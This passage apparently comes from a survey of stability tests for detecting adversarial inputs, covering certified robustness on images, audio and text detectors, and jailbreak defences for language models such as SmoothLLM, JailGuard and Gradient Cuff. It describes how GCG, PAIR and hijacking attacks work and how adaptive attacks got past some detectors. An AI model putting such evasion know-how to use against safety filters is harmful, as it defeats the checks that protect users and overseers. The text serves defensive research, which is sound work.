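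Two networks with the same design, training data and accuracy can differ greatly in the number of inputs on which they can be certified as locally robust. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They stopped training each network at 99.4% accuracy, then ran a leading verification program on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

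| L∞ distance, MNIST | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. In a second experiment, with networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the certified share had a standard deviation of 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the distance.

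Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including the 8 points from LipNeXt. The largest gain in each paper was between 2 and 10 points, and no paper gave confidence intervals. The comparison is a good reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that the gains are due to chance. The published methods train networks to be robust, whereas these small networks had ordinary training. The certified share on MNIST also drops steeply over the distances tested, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so a difference of 0.001 in how far a network's labels hold could change its certified share by about 30 points.

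Because of the same steepness, retraining a network can drastically change the false alarm rate even if accuracy stays the same. A defender who rejects uncertified inputs therefore has to recalibrate the rejection distance on benign inputs after each training run. Choosing the network that certifies the most test images doesn't always help, because its advantage may not carry over to other images. On MNIST, the networks that did best on 50 of the images also did best on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.97. On the Mars images, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so a network that seemed unusually stable on one set of images often lost much of its advantage on the next.

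## Evidence from speech, text and prompts to language models

The stability tests described so far work on images, where a defender can change every pixel slightly and expect the correct label to stay the same. A defender can do the same with sound but not with words. A language model's reply also isn't a single label, so a test for prompts needs another way to decide whether the output has changed.

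### What counts as nearby

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second for speech, that trace the height of the sound wave. An attacker can change all of them slightly, so L2 and L∞ distances apply as they do to images. Researchers also measure the loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels. At −36 decibels, a typical level for the attacks below, the largest change is about 1/63 of the recording's highest peak. A speech recogniser returns a transcript, which can change by a word or two under harmless noise, so a detector has to measure how much the transcript changes.

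A pixel can be changed by as little as 0.007, but the smallest change to a text is to replace, add or delete one character or word, and that can change the correct label. If someone adds "not" to "the film was good", a classifier that keeps its label is wrong. It would therefore be undesirable to guarantee that the label stays the same after any one-word change. Detectors for text usually try only synonyms, so which texts count as "nearby" depends on the quality of the thesaurus.

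### Comparing half a recording with the whole

In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) first tried defences borrowed from image research, such as rounding or smoothing the sound wave. Rounding cut the success rate of one attack on spoken commands from 84% to 2.1%. But attacks they designed to get past these defences on a speech-to-text system succeeded at least 90% of the time.

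Their own detector transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. It measures the difference by word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted divided by the number of words in the reference. For a benign recording transcribed as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", the first half gave "then good bye said the raps", so one word in six differed. For an adversarial recording transcribed as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half gave "he goes cancer", which matches none of the first three words.

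Cutting a recording in half changes it a lot, but the effect on a correct transcript is predictable. The detector had an AUROC of 0.936 on recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. A small neural network trained on both benign and adversarial recordings scored only 0.712 and 0.645. Yang and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate at a chosen threshold for these tests. They did not apply the detector to one-word commands, which are too short for the comparison.

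Yang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the detector. When attacker and defender both split the recording in half, AUROC fell to 0.607. Splitting at a random point raised it to 0.889, and they concluded that the method could resist adaptive attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among the thirteen defences they re-tested in 2020. They doubted the original result because the attacker could make changes of any size. Such an attacker should always succeed, if only by drowning out the recording, so a success rate below 100% suggested a fault in the attack. Their own attack produced the target transcript and passed the random-split detector every time. Its median L∞ change was 46 on a scale of 65,536, about 12% more than the 41 needed without the detector.

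### Replacing rare words

Attacks on text classifiers often replace words with synonyms. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, found that the replacements tend to be rarer than the original words. Their detector, FGWS, reverses this:

1. Find the words that occur less often in the training data than a set cut-off.
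2. Replace each with its most common synonym or near-synonym, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Measure how far the classifier's confidence in its original label falls.
4. Reject the text if the fall exceeds a threshold.

In one example, a classifier rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" as positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the rating became negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored both original words, which made the rating positive again and lowered confidence in the negative label by about 56 percentage points. The example also shows that the "synonyms" used in these attacks can differ enough in meaning that a reader could reasonably find the altered text less positive.

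Mozes and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that FGWS rejected at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. These are the results for RoBERTa, the strongest classifier they tested, on full film reviews from IMDb and on single sentences from SST-2:

| | IMDb | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 9.3% | 11.4% |
| Detection rate, random synonyms | 83.5% | 61.3% |
| Detection rate, most damaging synonym for each word | 92.0% | 74.7% |
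| Detection rate, genetic search | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| Detection rate, PWWS | 76.4% | 65.6% |

PWWS also orders its word replacements by how much each word matters to the label. Mozes and colleagues used adversarial examples to choose FGWS's word-frequency cut-off, so FGWS is not purely a benign-only detector. Those examples came from the second attack in the table, which FGWS detected best on both datasets.

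An attacker could evade FGWS by choosing replacements as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, this restriction made the attacks much less effective because it left fewer words to choose from. Mozes and colleagues left open how well FGWS would detect the attacks that still succeeded.

Another approach is to replace words at random and take a vote among the resulting labels, similar to region-based classification for images. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) compares two kinds of replacement. Replacing many words with a meaningless token destroyed the meaning of benign texts and lowered accuracy on them. Using synonyms instead kept accuracy on benign texts high and often restored the right label for adversarial texts.

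### Counting refusals across altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request it was trained to refuse. The GCG attack searches for a string of odd characters to add to the request, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary sentences. Neither makes a small change. In one set of GCG prompts, the added string accounted for 95 of 168 characters on average. Stability tests for prompts therefore rely on the attack being fragile, even though the change may be large.

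*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. If more than half of the copies produce a jailbroken response, it returns one of those responses. Otherwise, it returns one of the responses that was not jailbroken. This majority rule is fixed in advance, so it doesn't need to be calibrated on benign or adversarial prompts.

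Voting across altered copies strengthens the defense when most copies break the attack, but weakens it when few do. If each copy has an 80% chance of breaking the attack, a vote across ten copies stops it 99.4% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, the vote stops it only 15% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

The GCG attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the model Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1% when it replaced random characters in more than six copies of each prompt. The PAIR attack uses ordinary sentences, which misspellings disrupt less, and SmoothLLM only halved its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

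Misspellings also make benign prompts harder to answer. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) cites this loss as a reason to use changes that preserve meaning.

### Comparing the content of responses

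SmoothLLM looks for refusals, so it can miss attacks that don't lead to one, such as hijacking attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document to make the model do a different task. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; figures from the 2025 revision) makes eight variants of a prompt and compares the content of the model's responses to them. It creates the variants by adding punctuation, inserting the word "[Mask]", or translating the prompt into another language and back. It inserts more masks into sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words, since jailbreaks often repeat their instructions.

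JailGuard converts each response into a list of numbers and computes its similarity to every response, including itself. It rescales each response's similarities to add up to 1, then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much these sets of similarities differ between responses. It rejects the prompt if any pair differs by 0.02 or more, or if the model refuses all eight variants.

One unusual response can be enough for JailGuard to reject a prompt. When two of three responses are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.9 to them, the divergence is about 0.005 and the prompt passes. If the similarity is 0.8 instead, the divergence is about 0.022 and JailGuard rejects the prompt.

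On GPT-3.5, JailGuard detected 86.1% of 4,000 jailbreaks and hijacking attacks and falsely flagged 13.8% of 6,000 benign prompts. SmoothLLM's best version detected 45.0% of the same attacks and falsely flagged about 6% of the benign prompts. The comparison favours JailGuard because Zhang and colleagues used 70% of this dataset, including attacks, to choose JailGuard's variants and threshold, then reported results on the whole dataset.

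Many false alarms came from open-ended requests. A request for chat group names can produce completely different answers each time, even if nobody has tampered with it. Using more variants increases the risk of a false alarm, since eight responses form 28 pairs and 32 responses form 496. As the number of variants rose from 2 to 32, the detection rate rose from 66% to 100%, but overall accuracy usually peaked between 6 and 14 variants.

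### Measuring how quickly refusals change

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, change the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, instead of rewriting the prompt. Embeddings can change by any small amount, so the test can again use a continuous neighbourhood.

The detector first runs the model ten times on the original prompt and records f, the share of responses that are not refusals. If f is below 0.5, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it makes ten small random shifts u₁ to u₁₀, adding the same shift to every word, and runs the model ten times for each. It estimates the gradient of f as

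g = Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ,

where μ = 0.02 sets the size of the shifts, and rejects the prompt if g is too long. If the model answers all ten times without a shift but refuses twice after one, that direction contributes (0.8 − 1)/0.02 = −10 times the shift.

Part of this apparent slope can be chance, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time and no small shift changes that rate. The true slope is zero, but f typically differs from its true value by about 0.09 in a sample of ten, and dividing by 0.02 makes the error in the slope nearly 5. A prompt the model never refuses gives an estimated slope of exactly zero. The second step may therefore detect occasional refusals as well as instability.

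Hu and colleagues set the gradient threshold using benign prompts alone, so that the two steps together rejected no more than 5% of them. The second step raised the detection rate from 69.8% to 88.3% on Llama 2 and from 29.6% to 74.3% on Vicuna. These rates are averages over six kinds of jailbreak, and they include prompts that the model refuses on its own, which for Vicuna was about 23%. Detection on Vicuna ranged from 49% for AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreaks, to 100% for requests encoded as strings of letters and digits.

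| Defence and model | Model runs for the check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Data used to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, Llama 2 | 110 | 76.3% | 0.4% | None (fixed) |
| SmoothLLM, Vicuna | 110 | 41.3% | 0% | None (fixed) |
| JailGuard, GPT-3.5 | 8 | 86.1% | 13.8% | Benign prompts and attacks |
| Gradient Cuff, Llama 2 | Up to 110 | 88.3% | 2.2% | Benign prompts |
| Gradient Cuff, Vicuna | Up to 110 | 74.3% | 3.4% | Benign prompts |

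The SmoothLLM figures come from Hu and colleagues, who changed 20% of the characters. The JailGuard row uses different attacks and benign prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

SmoothLLM has low false alarm rates, but it makes the model's answers worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Vicuna scored 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 46.2% with Gradient Cuff. False alarm rates don't reflect this damage because they include only the benign prompts that the system refuses, not those it answers wrongly because it altered them.

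Repeated runs may not be worth the extra computation if a simpler check works as well. LLaMA Guard, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content, detected 77.3% of the Vicuna attacks with a false alarm rate of 4.0%, close to Gradient Cuff's results. It detected 76.0% of the Llama 2 attacks, well below Gradient Cuff's 88.3%.

When their designers tested them against adaptive attacks, SmoothLLM and JailGuard lost little or no effectiveness, but Gradient Cuff's detection rate for PAIR on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. *The Attacker Moves Second* later reported that adaptive attackers could get past most of the other language-model defences it tested.

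### From test sets to working services

The results for these three defences come from experiments on collected prompts, so they give only rough estimates of performance and cost in a working service. Zhang and colleagues simulated deployment by sending repeated requests to GPT-3.5. They estimate that checking a prompt with eight variants would take one to two seconds if the variants ran in parallel, and would cost about $0.01 at the prices of the time. Hu and colleagues found that, with batching, Gradient Cuff could run ten times as many queries in about 1.3 times the original time.

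False alarm rates could be quite different in a working service. Hu and colleagues took their benign prompts from a public chatbot site, removed toxic prompts, very short ones and those that weren't instructions, and drew the 100 test prompts from what remained. A real service also receives the kinds of prompts they removed. Attacks made up 40% of JailGuard's test set. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of JailGuard's alarms would be correct.

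The models in these experiments are also old. In a test with 100 attacks, replacing GPT-3.5 with the newer GPT-4o raised the detection rate of each kind of JailGuard variant by 2 to 13 percentage points, but the test did not measure false alarms. A company could measure how often a detector would reject its users' prompts by running it on live traffic without blocking any prompts. Estimating the detection rate would be harder, because someone would have to find the attacks that the detector missed.
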